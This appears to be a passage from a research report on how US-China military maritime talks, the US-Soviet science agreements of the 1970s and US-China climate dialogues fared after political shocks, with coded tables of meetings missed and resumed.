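The MMCA borrowed INCSEA's yearly consultations, alternating hosts and confidential discussion. The Americans avoided the words "incidents at sea" because of their Cold War associations, and they left out much of INCSEA's substance. Kan describes the MMCA as an agreement "to talk about talking". It arranged meetings on maritime and air safety but set no rules of conduct and no procedure for communicating in a crisis. Two kinds of meeting developed under it, a yearly plenary led by a general or admiral from each country and working groups of more junior officers.

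The Americans wanted to use the MMCA meetings to discuss how ships and aircraft should behave when they met. The Chinese wanted the American ships and aircraft to stop collecting intelligence off their coast, inside the 200-nautical-mile zone where a coastal state controls fishing and minerals. This dispute blocked the MMCA so badly that in 2005 the Pentagon and the Chinese military set up a separate dialogue for policy disputes. It became the Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT), held yearly at the level of a deputy assistant secretary of defense, beginning in Washington in December 2006. A more senior forum, the Defense Consultative Talks, had existed since 1997. By 2006 the two militaries had three standing channels of different rank, so a forecaster can compare how each fared under the same shock.

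### From Belgrade to the arms sales of 2010

China suspended military contacts after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. The MMCA did not hold its 1999 plenary, and its next meeting of any kind was in March 2000, ten months after the bombing and two months after the senior Defense Consultative Talks resumed. The suspension had exceptions. A Chinese delegation that included military officers toured American air traffic control facilities from 9 to 20 May, beginning two days after the bombing.

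Washington restricted military contact with China after the EP-3 collision near Hainan in April 2001. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had already been reviewing the exchanges before the collision. A Pentagon memorandum of 30 April outlined a complete suspension, but the White House objected, and Rumsfeld settled for approving contacts case by case. The senior talks did not resume until December 2002, two years after the previous round.

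The MMCA did better. The two militaries held a special meeting in Guam on 14 and 15 September 2001, days after the September 11 attacks, to discuss how to avoid another collision and the right of a damaged aircraft to land. A working group followed in December and a plenary in April 2002. The collision does not strictly count as a political shock for the MMCA, because air safety is the channel's own subject, but it does count for the senior talks. The table lists both and marks the difference.

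No MMCA meetings took place in 2007, although no crisis had occurred. Kan reports that the agreement's status and value were in greater doubt by then. The two navies had held their first joint search and rescue exercise only in late 2006, after eight years of talks about it.

China suspended some military exchanges after the Bush administration notified Congress of arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008. An American official flew to Beijing in December to restart them and failed. He succeeded in late February 2009, when he held the Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT) almost exactly on schedule. The senior talks resumed in June 2009, more than six months late. In August, the two countries held a special meeting under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), six months after its plenary had been due. Chinese vessels had harassed an American surveillance ship, the USNS Impeccable,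 in March, when two cargo ships stopped directly in front of it and forced it to make an emergency halt.

China announced another suspension after the arms sales of January 2010 and declined to receive Defense Secretary Robert Gates that year. The MMCA still held a plenary in Honolulu that October, and the senior talks took place in December, less than six months late. The DPCT followed in April 2011, four months late, though the Chinese side now called them merely "working-level" talks. Kan puts "suspend" in quotation marks when she describes the episode, and the meeting dates support that choice. The suspension mainly affected high-profile visits by senior figures and did little more than delay the lower-ranking talks.

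### The cancellation of 2022 and the return

In April 2014, China's navy and 20 other Pacific navies reaffirmed their commitment to a common code of signals for chance encounters. That November, the American and Chinese defence ministers signed a memorandum on safe behaviour between ships, which repeated INCSEA's ban on aiming weapons in mock attacks. An annex on aircraft followed ten months later. The memorandum relied on the MMCA for reviewing these rules, so from 2014 the MMCA had something close to INCSEA's structure.

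Meetings became routine for a time. The two militaries met in Hawaii in May 2016 (Vaughn, *Pacific Fleet Holds Military Maritime Consultative Agreement Talks, Enhances Cooperation with PLA*, 2016) and held the yearly plenary in Qingdao that November (U.S. Pacific Command, 2016). After the failed video meeting of 2020, they met online in December 2021. In August 2022, China cancelled both the MMCA meetings and the DPCT because of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

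The DPCT resumed first, at the Pentagon on 8 and 9 January 2024. Breaking Defense's *‘Important step’: US, China resume military-to-military policy talks after comms freeze* (2024) reported that these talks usually settle details of planned exchanges and then turn to policy disputes, which may be why they resumed before the more specialised meetings. An MMCA working group met in Honolulu on 3 and 4 April, twenty months after the visit. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-China military talks on air and maritime safety resume* reported that it was the first to meet in person since 2019, with about eighteen officials on each side. A full annual session followed in November 2024.

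MMCA meetings continued without a visible break after the change of US president. A working group met in Shanghai on 2 and 3 April 2025, ten weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, and a second working group and the plenary met in Honolulu from 18 to 20 November (DVIDS's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (2025)). In 2026, a working group met in Hawaii in May, and the yearly session took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, overlapping with Xi and Trump's meeting in Shenzhen. The two sides reviewed the past year's compliance with the 2014 rules, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

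The two sides also discussed the working group meeting expected in 2027. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reported that they agreed on an agenda, whereas China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) mentioned only an exchange of ideas.

### Meetings held against meetings due

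Kan's chronology covers MMCA meetings from 1998 to 2012, and a later edition, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, adds the August 2013 plenary. Ten of the sixteen plenaries due from 1998 to 2013 took place. There was no plenary in 1999, 2001, 2004, 2007, 2009 or 2011, but a working group or special meeting took place in each of those years except 2007. The two sides therefore met in some form in fifteen of the sixteen years.

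Three of the six missed MMCA plenaries came after a political shock: the embassy bombing, the EP-3 collision and the 2008 arms sales. The other three, in 2004, 2007 and 2011, did not. Since plenaries were sometimes missed without a shock, some of the misses after a crisis might have happened anyway.

The record is patchier from 2014 on. The yearly session took place in 2016, 2024, 2025 and 2026. The militaries also met in 2019 and 2021, though it is unclear whether those meetings were full sessions. They did not meet in 2020, 2022 or 2023, and it is not known whether they met in 2014, 2015, 2017 or 2018. Of the 25 years with a known result, the two militaries met at least once in 21 (84 percent) and held a full session in 14 to 16.

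The DPCT have a shorter record. They met six times from 2006 to 2012, twice in 2009 and not at all in 2007 or 2010. The next recorded meetings were in September 2021, eleven months before China cancelled the talks, and in January 2024.

### Why the two records differ

The Naval Institute essay explains the difference by the rank of the two agreements. INCSEA is an agreement between governments, which Warner signed for the president and Gorshkov for the Soviet premier. The MMCA is an agreement between two defence ministries, and China's leaders can order their ministry to break it off. The Harlan County episode partly supports this explanation, because the legal consequences of missing a review helped save that one. But INCSEA has the same rank today as in 1980, and there has been no review since 2021.

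The essay also points to a loss of discretion. Cold War navies documented infractions quietly, whereas commanders now often learn of an alleged offence from social media. In October 2023 the Pentagon released footage of some of the more than 180 Chinese interceptions of American aircraft that it considered risky. After such publicity a Chinese admiral is unlikely to admit, as the Soviet admiral did, that a pilot flew badly. The loss of discretion explains why a review might achieve less, but it does not explain why a government would cancel one.

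Shared interest explains more of the survival of the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement (INCSEA). The Soviet Union had built a navy that sailed the world's oceans and wanted the same freedom of movement as the Americans. After Soviet frigates deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea in 1988, the two governments settled the dispute the following year with a joint statement that all warships may pass peacefully through coastal waters without asking permission. Pedrozo adds that INCSEA gave the Soviet navy a relationship with its American counterpart that the Soviet army lacked, and raised its standing at home. These benefits gave the officers who hosted the reviews their own reason to keep them going.

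China's military wanted an end to American surveillance, which the MMCA could not deliver. In 2009 it proposed shifting the agreement from safety at sea to planning joint exercises. At the 2010 plenary its delegates denied that an accident was possible, arguing that any collision would be the Americans' fault for being there. A government that expects little from a meeting loses little by cancelling it, and if the other side is eager to talk, it can cancel to apply pressure. Kan records a long American debate over whether the value US officials place on the contacts has given the Chinese military this leverage.

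Some sceptics doubt that better talks would help at all. In 2009, when the harassment of the Impeccable revived calls for a US-China INCSEA, the former State Department official Randy Schriver replied that the MMCA was already one in all but name. He thought China cared more about stopping American reconnaissance than about the agreement it had signed. Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, argued in 2011 that the ordinary international collision rules were enough, and that a special agreement would mark the relationship as abnormal.

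Pedrozo, who had served as a legal adviser in MMCA investigations, objected that an agreement between navies would not bind the fishing boats, cargo ships and civilian patrol vessels responsible for most of the harassment from 2005 to 2009. He also argued that China's navy was too small to merit the status that INCSEA had given the Soviet navy. This second argument has become less convincing, as China commissioned its first aircraft carrier in September 2012, the year his article appeared.

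Supporters of a US-China INCSEA, such as the retired Rear Admiral Eric McVadon, thought it could commit China's top leaders to avoiding collisions and provide a safety valve. The rules of 2014 and 2015 partly tested that hope, and the result favours the sceptics. According to Pentagon figures, there were 180 risky interceptions between 2021 and 2023, more than in the whole previous decade (Clark, *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*). American officials said that unsafe behaviour had already been falling for several months when the MMCA talks resumed in April 2024, so the talks could not have caused the improvement. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who was then about to take command of US forces in the Pacific, believed that Chinese crews had been flying and sailing aggressively on orders. If so, the same political decisions probably determine both how the crews behave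 and whether the meetings take place.

This weakens the case for the MMCA as a means of preventing collisions, but not the case for expecting the channel to survive. It has resumed after every suspension, in five to twenty months, even though its critics were largely right about its results.

### The coded cases

The table has the same seven columns as the August 2022 table and replaces two of its open entries, the MMCA and the DPCT. Months are complete months since the shock. A special MMCA meeting counts as a meeting because it serves the channel's purpose. If only plenaries counted, the MMCA rows for 2001 and 2008 would change to missed meetings. "Consultative Talks" are the senior Defense Consultative Talks. The table omits the DPCT for 2014, 2017 and 2025, and the Consultative Talks after 2010, because their results are not known.

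| Channel | Shock | Next due meeting | Who acted | Outcome within 12 months | Months to next meeting | State after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCSEA | Afghanistan, Dec 1979 | May 1980 | Nobody; US considered delay | Continued | 4 | Active |
| INCSEA | Poland, Dec 1981 | Spring 1982 | Nobody; US limited travel | Continued | About 5 | Active |
| INCSEA | Korean airliner, Sept 1983 | Spring 1984 | Nobody | Continued | About 8 | Active |
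| INCSEA | Nicholson killing, Mar 1985 (extra) | May 1985 | US | Continued, six months late | About 7 | Active |
| INCSEA | Crimea, Mar 2014 | About Nov 2014 | Not known | Probably suspended; revived 2015 | 14 | Active |
| INCSEA | Ukraine, Feb 2022 | Mid-2022 | Not known | Missed; since hollowed out | None in 57 | Due Feb 2027 |
| US-China military contacts | Tiananmen, June 1989 | No fixed date | US | Suspended; revived 1993 | More than 50 | Active, without arms sales |
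| MMCA | Belgrade, May 1999 | July 1999 | China | Suspended, then revived | 10 | Active |
| Consultative Talks | Belgrade, May 1999 | Oct 1999 | China | Suspended, then revived | 8 | Active |
| MMCA | EP-3, Apr 2001 (own subject) | About June 2001 | US limited contacts | Continued | 5 | Active |
| Consultative Talks | EP-3, Apr 2001 | Dec 2001 | US | Suspended; revived 2002 | 20 | Active |
| MMCA | Arms sales, Oct 2008 | Feb 2009 | China | Continued, six months late | 10 | Active |
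| DPCT | Arms sales, Oct 2008 | Feb 2009 | China | Continued | 4 | Active |
| Consultative Talks | Arms sales, Oct 2008 | Dec 2008 | China | Suspended, then revived | 8 | Active |
| MMCA | Arms sales, Jan 2010 | About Aug 2010 | China | Continued | 8 | Active |
| DPCT | Arms sales, Jan 2010 | Dec 2010 | China | Continued, four months late | 14 | Active |
| Consultative Talks | Arms sales, Jan 2010 | June 2010 | China | Continued, under six months late | 10 | Not known |
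| MMCA | Hacking charges, May 2014 | Aug 2014 | Nobody known | Not known; new rules signed Nov 2014 | Not known | Active |
| MMCA | Trump succeeds Obama, Jan 2017 (change of government) | Nov 2017 | Nobody known | Not known | Not known | Active |
| MMCA | Pelosi visit, Aug 2022 | Dec 2022 | China | Suspended; revived 2024 | 20 | Due Aug 2027; active in 2026 |
| DPCT | Pelosi visit, Aug 2022 | Sept 2022 | China | Suspended; revived 2024 | 17 | Due Aug 2027 |
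| MMCA | Trump succeeds Biden, Jan 2025 (change of government) | Spring 2025 | Nobody | Continued | 2 | Due Jan 2030; active in 2026 |

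## The eleven US-Soviet science agreements of the 1970s

The Incidents at Sea reviews survived 1980 partly because of a legal argument that applied to no other channel. The eleven agreements on scientific and technical cooperation that the United States and the Soviet Union signed between 1972 and 1974 are better evidence of what usually happens, because they were similar channels facing the same crises. All eleven were in force when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Five years later, four had expired, and six had gone without meetings of the committees meant to run them. Only the atomic energy agreement kept at least three quarters of its exchanges.

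The agreements came out of three summits between Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev:

- 1972: science and technology, environmental protection, space, and medical science and public health
- 1973: agriculture, transportation, studies of the world ocean, and atomic energy
- 1974: energy, housing and other construction, and artificial heart research

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's Secretary of State, promoted the agreements as a centrepiece of his effort to improve relations with the Soviet Union, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004). Under most of them, a joint committee of senior officials approved a programme, working groups covered each field, and scientists visited each other and shared data on individual projects. A government could therefore stop the officials from meeting while letting the scientists continue.

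### The cuts after Afghanistan

The Carter administration kept the agreements but cut activity under them. It postponed all high-level meetings and new projects, and officials then reviewed the remaining exchanges one by one, favouring work that clearly benefited the United States, attracted little attention or concerned human health. In the first half of 1980, exchanges ran at 25 percent of their level a year earlier, according to declassified government files in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements* folder.

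The files also give figures for most of the individual agreements. Those for 1982 cover American participation only.

| Agreement | First half of 1980 against first half of 1979 | 1982 against 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | About 25% | 11% |
| Environment | Under 40% | 45% |
| Space | About 30% | No figure |
| Health and artificial heart | Lower; no figure | 54% |
| Agriculture | 0 | 21% |
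| Transportation | 0 | 50% |
| World ocean | Lower; no figure | 5% |
| Atomic energy | Lower; no figure | 75% |
| Energy | Almost 0 | 0 |
| Housing | 30% | No figure |

Much of this decline did not appear in the official record. In mid-1980 the government still listed 236 active projects under the eleven agreements and reported ending only one. The total included eight in agriculture, although the Agriculture Department's report listed none, and five in transportation, where nobody had travelled. In May 1980 the National Security Council approved a three-year extension of the transportation agreement when no work was being done under it.

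Both governments kept the agriculture channel frozen. The United States postponed the joint committee's meeting in January 1980, then offered to plan a smaller programme by letter or through a meeting of less senior officials. The Soviet side refused to do anything without the full committee and stopped sending its farm statistics, though the Americans kept sending theirs. Less senior officials met in July 1982, which allowed two American teams to visit the Soviet Union that summer. One collected more than 500 varieties of wild forage plants and the other inspected the grain crop.

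Large investments did not protect conspicuous projects. Under the energy agreement, the United States had built a $10 million component for a Soviet pilot plant that generated electricity from hot, electrically charged gas. The Soviet Union had spent about $20 million on a related test facility. Officials halted the American delivery because it was too visible, and the component went into storage. Meanwhile, Soviet physicists working under the atomic energy agreement stayed at Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, to work on experiments that had taken years to plan.

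In its 1983 report to Congress, the State Department put activity under the agreements still in force at roughly 20 percent of the 1979 level. That baseline appears to cover all eleven agreements, in which case the figure overstates the decline in those still in force. Counting visits can also understate what an agreement achieved. Activity under the ocean agreement fell to 5 percent, but in the autumn of 1981, 13 American scientists joined an Antarctic expedition aboard a Soviet polar ship under that agreement. The ship time was worth about $1.25 million, and the Americans spent about $80,000 on travel and freight.

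### Renewal dates and the next two crises

Like the US-China science agreement of 1979, the eleven US-Soviet agreements ran for fixed terms, so Washington could end one by declining to renew it. In December 1981, as part of its response to martial law in Poland, the Reagan administration decided not to renew the agreements on space, energy, and science and technology. These three expired between May and July 1982.

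Timing helped some of the other agreements. The administration decided to extend the environment agreement in November 1981, a month before the Polish crisis, and renewed the ocean agreement on 15 December, two days after martial law began. The health and artificial heart agreements also received new terms, to 1987, and the administration was known to favour work on health, safety and the environment, so timing was not the whole explanation.

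An agreement could end even if it was useful to the United States. A secret paper from early 1984 in the Reagan Library folder describes the space agreement as one of the few that had clearly benefited the American side more. NASA had been receiving scans of cosmonauts' spines after long flights, which it could not get anywhere else. Space cooperation had begun to weaken before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Whelan's *Soviet Attitude Toward International Cooperation in Space* recounts that plans to dock the American shuttle with a Soviet Salyut station stalled in 1978, when the United States postponed the next meetings to review the project.

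Some of the space work outlived the agreement. A Soviet satellite carried American research equipment in December 1983 under separate arrangements between NASA and a Moscow institute. A project to locate ships and aircraft in distress by satellite had moved in 1980 to an agreement that included Canada and France. The two governments signed a new space agreement in April 1987, about a month short of five years after the old one expired. The space agreement therefore narrowly counts as revived, while the energy agreement and the science and technology agreement count as lapsed.

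The transportation agreement was due for renewal in June 1983, and Washington ended the talks on it after a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner that September. Reagan said the suspension would last "so long as they threaten the safety of civil aviation". All the recent exchanges under the agreement had concerned civil aviation, including a shared signal format for air traffic control. The crisis therefore involved the same subject as the dialogue, as the EP-3 collision did with the US-China maritime talks. Washington renewed the atomic energy and housing agreements at about this time.

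### Environment and climate, 1980 to 1985

The environment agreement, whose text appears in EPA's *U.S. and U.S.S.R. Sign Environmental Cooperation Treaty* (1972), called for a joint committee that would normally meet once a year, alternately in Washington and Moscow. Between sessions, a coordinator on each side supervised the projects. The agreement renewed automatically every five years unless one government gave six months' notice. Its subjects included water pollution, nature reserves, earthquake prediction and climate.

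The climate group had three projects. The first dealt with computer models of the climate, reconstructions of past climates and records of recent ones. The second studied how ozone, carbon dioxide and airborne particles affect the climate, and the third looked for effects of changes in the sun. American officials ranked climate, nature conservation and earthquake prediction among the subjects from which the United States gained most.

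The joint committee had approved a full programme for 1980 when it met in December 1979, a few weeks before the invasion, so scientists still had a plan to work from after Washington barred further planning sessions. Even so, the two sides exchanged only 52 specialists in the first half of 1980, down from 139 a year earlier, and about a third of the 42 projects were active. In climate, three Americans made short visits to the Soviet Union and a fourth stayed for three months, but no Soviet scientists visited the United States.

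Individual scientists also had to decide whether to attend meetings in the Soviet Union. A group of American specialists in past climates had accepted an invitation to a symposium in Siberia in July 1980. *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication* (Doel, 2025) describes how their leader, John Imbrie of Brown University, asked colleagues what to do. One wanted to make a small personal protest against the invasion, while another thought it important to maintain contacts. The State Department unofficially offered them a way to withdraw, but four went.

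The decline continued after the first shock. Between fiscal years 1981 and 1982, the hours that American officials and scientists spent on the programme fell from 8,674 to 5,940, and federal funding fell from $277,000 to $195,500. The number of Soviet visitors dropped from 69 to 37, with climate among the fields affected. Soviet officials complained that they could hardly justify the expense while Washington refused to resume the yearly committee meetings. The suspension of flights by the Soviet airline Aeroflot after martial law in Poland made travel harder, and budget cuts reduced what American agencies could do. Only nature conservation seemed largely unaffected.

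By early 1984 the ban on high-level contacts had left the American side of the joint committee without a chairman, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had trouble arranging even routine business. The environment agreement was one of five for which the State Department said it had "retained the cooperative structure while watching them atrophy", along with those on agriculture, the ocean, health and the artificial heart. Some joint environmental work continued, however. In August 1983 Moscow zoos sent three young Siberian tigers to the United States, and that winter scientists from both countries studied pollution over the Pacific from a Soviet ship.

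Reagan announced in June 1984 that his government had taken steps to revive the environment, housing, health and agriculture agreements. He said their work had waned because the joint committees had not met (Reagan Library, 1984). He did not mention that both his administration and Carter's had refused to hold the meetings. The agriculture agreement was not revived until June 1985, when the two sides signed a protocol that provided for scientific cooperation and a yearly exchange of young farmers (Los Angeles Times, *U.S., Soviets Revive Farm Accord Frozen Over Afghanistan*).

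The environment agreement recovered well. Waxmonsky (1988), in *U.S.-USSR Cooperation in Environmental Policy*, reported that the two countries had exchanged about 2,200 specialists under it in eight years. He was the American official who managed the agreement, so he had reason to present it favourably. His figure averages about 275 people a year, close to the pace of early 1979. If he counted in the same way, later years must have made up for those with fewer exchanges. By then American scientists were visiting Moscow to discuss the ozone layer, and in 1991 a Soviet weather satellite carried a NASA instrument to map it. The agreement outlasted the Soviet Union, and the United States renegotiated it with Russia in 1994, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service.

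Doel found that many American participants remember the 1980s as a golden age of joint work, but judging by the figures, this was true only of the later years. Those who stopped going are also less likely to have shared such memories, so interviews with participants probably make the freeze look milder than it was.

### The academies of sciences

The two countries' national academies had run their own exchange programme since 1959, independently of the eleven agreements. In February 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences suspended joint seminars and workshops for six months in protest at the internal exile of Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident. It later extended the ban until 1985. But the academy let individual scientists decide according to their own consciences whether to make visits, and these continued, as did a new dialogue on arms control.

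The academy exchanges survived, but their volume fell about 70 percent, from 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s. There was no order to stop the visits. The National Research Council, the academy's research arm, attributes the decline to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, which paid for the programme.

The academy also ran the physics work under the government's science and technology agreement, so its protest affected an official channel. When the academy suspended large meetings, the Soviet side halted all cooperation in physics. In 1981 and 1982, physicists in the programme attended workshops in Sweden, Hungary and Denmark. Meeting in third countries avoided some of the obstacles but could not replace months of work in each other's laboratories.

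The academy ended its ban in 1985, even though Sakharov was still in exile. Its council had concluded that contact with the Soviet academy had declined so far that the American academy could no longer hope to help persecuted scientists. Because of the suspension, the Americans had lost the channel they wanted to use to apply pressure.

### Scientific value and the quarrel over who gained

Catherine Ailes, an analyst at the research institute SRI International, and the consultant Arthur Pardee evaluated one of the eleven agreements, on science and technology, from its start in 1972 to its end in 1982. According to Carey's *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, a review of their 1986 book, they found that a few working groups quickly produced respectable work, while several had little to show. The end of the agreement cut off some groups that had started late.

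The National Science Foundation's reports fit that picture. The Foundation considered physics among the best examples of international cooperation, because American skill in experiments complemented Soviet strength in theory. In work on heat transfer, Soviet laboratory analysis helped Americans interpret Voyager spacecraft data on Io, a moon of Jupiter. That project had begun only in 1979 and had three years to run. The Americans phased out the chemical catalysis project because they decided that the Soviet side was gaining far more.

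Critics thought this imbalance was typical. In *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Phillips (1986) argued that Moscow planned its exchanges centrally and chose visitors whose work could help its weapons industry. These visitors came from institutes that trained military engineers, while the typical American on a long exchange studied Soviet politics, history or languages. Americans also had trouble reaching the best Soviet laboratories. Phillips thought published articles were no substitute for a visit, because the Soviet Union was good at theory and needed the practical know-how that people pass on in person. He quoted a 1975 finding by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, that the exchange of know-how "may favor the Soviet Union".

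His examples of unequal exchanges of visitors come mostly from a separate academic exchange programme, so they apply only partly to the eleven agreements. Under the atomic energy agreement, Soviet scientists spent 254 person-weeks in the United States in fiscal year 1982, and Americans spent 22 in the Soviet Union. Visitor counts leave out contributions such as the particle detector, worth about $4 million, that the Soviet side supplied to Fermilab. The exchange cost the Energy Department about $80,000 a year.

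The agencies that reported these benefits ran the programmes and wanted to keep them, so their claims need checking against other assessments. Intelligence analysts reviewing the first half of 1980 saw a net loss of American technology in the space field, a net gain in building materials, and little transfer either way in science and technology, where few exchanges had taken place. An academy panel under Dale Corson of Cornell University concluded in 1982 that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, much of it useful to its military, but that open scientific contact accounted for an insignificant part. The panel acknowledged that Moscow had given some exchange visitors intelligence assignments. More than 25 American evaluations from the 1970s and early 1980s broadly agreed that little sensitive technology had leaked through the exchanges, mainly because they seldom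 touched military subjects. They also found that the best projects had narrow aims and partners of similar ability.

The critics were probably right about some exchanges but wrong about the programme as a whole. Which side benefited more did not determine which agreements survived. Washington let the space agreement expire although its officials thought the United States was gaining more from it. It extended the health agreement although the American coordinators of the cancer work believed the Soviet side was gaining more.

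### The coded cases

The table codes the invasion of Afghanistan, which affected all eleven agreements at once. Its last column gives their status in December 1984, so it also reflects the two later crises. The Polish crisis adds eleven more channel-shock pairs, and three of those agreements expired. The airliner shootdown adds eight pairs. Only the transportation agreement ended, although Washington also cancelled a visit by the director of the National Institutes of Health.

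All eleven rows reflect one American decision, made in January 1980, so they form a single cluster. The differences between them are more useful, because the crisis and the decision were the same for all. Under the rule on hollowing out, two years of missed meetings put the environment agreement, whose scientists kept visiting each other, in the same class as the agriculture agreement, under which almost nothing happened. To show this difference, the table records what the experts did as well as what the committees did.

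| Channel | Shock | Next due meeting | Who acted | Outcome within 12 months | Months to next meeting | State after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Afghanistan, Dec 1979 | Mar 1980 | US, Jan 1980 | Committee suspended; some projects continued | None known before expiry | Expired July 1982; lapsed |
| Environment | Afghanistan, Dec 1979 | About Dec 1980 | US, Jan 1980 | Committee suspended; projects continued | At least 54 (committee); experts kept meeting | In force; hollowed out, projects active |
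| Space | Afghanistan, Dec 1979 | Mar 1980 (planetary group) | US, Jan 1980 | Planetary group suspended; other projects continued | 21 (planetary group) | Expired May 1982; successor Apr 1987 |
| Health | Afghanistan, Dec 1979 | Feb 1980 | US, Jan 1980 | Committee suspended; projects continued | At least 54 (committee); experts kept meeting | In force; hollowed out, projects active |
| Agriculture | Afghanistan, Dec 1979 | Jan 1980 | US, Jan 1980; USSR refused substitutes | Suspended | About 30 (junior officials) | In force; hollowed out until June 1985 |
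| Transportation | Afghanistan, Dec 1979 | Early 1980 | US, Jan 1980 | Suspended; expert meetings revived | 8 (aviation experts) | Expired June 1983; renewal talks ended after airliner |
| World ocean | Afghanistan, Dec 1979 | Mar 1980 | US, Jan 1980 | Committee suspended; projects continued | Not known (committee); experts kept meeting | In force; hollowed out, renewal due that month |
| Atomic energy | Afghanistan, Dec 1979 | Not known | US, Jan 1980 | Continued at a lower level | Not known; experiments did not stop | Active; renewed 1983 |
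| Energy | Afghanistan, Dec 1979 | Jan 1980 | US, Jan 1980 | Suspended, except to finish reports | About 9 (experts) | Expired June 1982; lapsed |
| Housing | Afghanistan, Dec 1979 | Mar 1980 | US, Jan 1980 | Committee suspended; a few projects continued | At least 54 (committee); experts kept meeting | In force; hollowed out |
| Artificial heart | Afghanistan, Dec 1979 | Feb 1980 (with health) | US, Jan 1980 | Committee suspended; no exchanges in first six months | Not known | In force; hollowed out |

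## US-China climate and science cooperation

The US-Soviet environment agreement kept the same name and joint committee through a long freeze, so the two governments had something to return to when relations improved. American and Chinese climate officials have had no such agreement. From 2013 they dealt with each other through a working group, then two envoys, then the envoys and a second working group. At the end of 2026 they have no known official channel. US elections stopped the talks twice, once for 51 months and once for 23 months so far. The only foreign crisis that stopped them, Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, interrupted the envoys' talks for three months.

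The 1979 US-China agreement on science and technology is still in force, though in a narrower form.

### The working group of 2013

On 13 April 2013 the two governments announced a Climate Change Working Group in their *Joint China-US Statement on Climate Change* (China Daily, 2013). It was to report to the Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED), a yearly meeting of senior ministers and officials. Todd Stern, the US climate envoy, and Xie Zhenhua, a vice chairman of China's economic planning commission, led it jointly (China Daily, 2013). That July it began five projects, which the podcast episode *Positive Breakthroughs* lists as vehicle emissions, carbon capture, energy efficiency, greenhouse gas data and smart electricity grids.

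The U.S.-China Climate Change Working Group soon faced a political shock, the hacking charges of May 2014. It still delivered its yearly report to the S&ED in July (U.S.-China Climate Change Working Group, 2014), and in November Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their countries' climate plans together. Gupta (2024), in *Biden-Xi Woodside Summit and the Slow Rehabilitation of US-PRC Ties*, calls that announcement "a key lubricant" for the Paris Agreement of December 2015.

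The S&ED met for the last time in June 2016. In April 2017 Donald Trump and Xi replaced it with a new dialogue in four parts, none of them on climate. On 1 June Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Neither government is known to have announced the end of the working group. It was not based on a treaty and had no schedule apart from the S&ED's, so it could end without either government formally closing it.

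### Envoys, and a group that did not meet

Joe Biden made John Kerry his climate envoy, and China brought back Xie. The two held talks in Shanghai in mid-April 2021, nearly 51 months after Obama left office. On 10 November 2021, at the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow, they announced a Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s.

That group had still not met when China suspended climate talks the following August, one of its eight measures in response to Pelosi's visit. Relations began to thaw in late September, and at their summit in Bali on 14 November 2022 Biden and Xi agreed to reopen talks on climate, public health, agriculture and food security. According to Glaser, Kerry met Xie at the UN climate conference in Egypt in the days after Bali. Kerry went to Beijing for talks in the summer of 2023, while the military talks remained suspended.

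On 14 November 2023 Kerry and Xie issued the Sunnylands statement, in which the two governments committed to work more closely on cutting methane and to put the Glasgow group into operation. The group met in Washington on 8 and 9 May 2024, two and a half years after its announcement. By then John Podesta and Liu Zhenmin had replaced Kerry and Xie. Tsinghua University's *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action* lists the energy transition, methane, deforestation, the reuse of materials, and low-carbon cities and provinces among the topics discussed.

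The second meeting took place in Beijing from 4 to 6 September 2024. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold meeting on enhancing climate action* (2024) reports that officials discussed how each country was carrying out its 2030 climate targets and preparing its 2035 targets, and that they welcomed technical exchanges already under way. No later meeting is on public record.

The 2022 suspension therefore lasted three months if measured by the envoys' talks, or 21 months if measured by the working group. The shorter figure is the better measure of the damage from Pelosi's visit, because the working group had already gone almost nine months without meeting before China's suspension. Official contact was hard to arrange even at the time of the Sunnylands statement. *US-China Dialogue Identifies Priority Areas for Climate Cooperation*, from the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation,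 observed that the two central governments had found it difficult to meet officially despite their announcements in 2021 and 2023.

### The position in 2026

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and again ordered the country out of the Paris Agreement. CGTN reported that the exit took effect on 27 January 2026. Nilsen and Paddison's *The US is sitting out the most consequential climate summit* reports that his administration also abolished the State Department's Office of Global Change, which had represented the United States in climate negotiations, and dismissed its last negotiators. Early in 2026 it moved to leave the underlying UN climate convention, a step no other country had taken, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *The Global Fallout From America's Climate Retreat* (2026).

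China has continued with UN climate diplomacy without the United States. In June 2026 its environment minister told other governments that the UN process would not stop "or even slow down" because some countries were absent (AsiaOne, *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says*, 2026). A month earlier, China was among 141 countries that voted for a UN resolution on governments' climate obligations, while the United States was one of eight that voted against it (Council on Foreign Relations, *China and Climate*, 2026).

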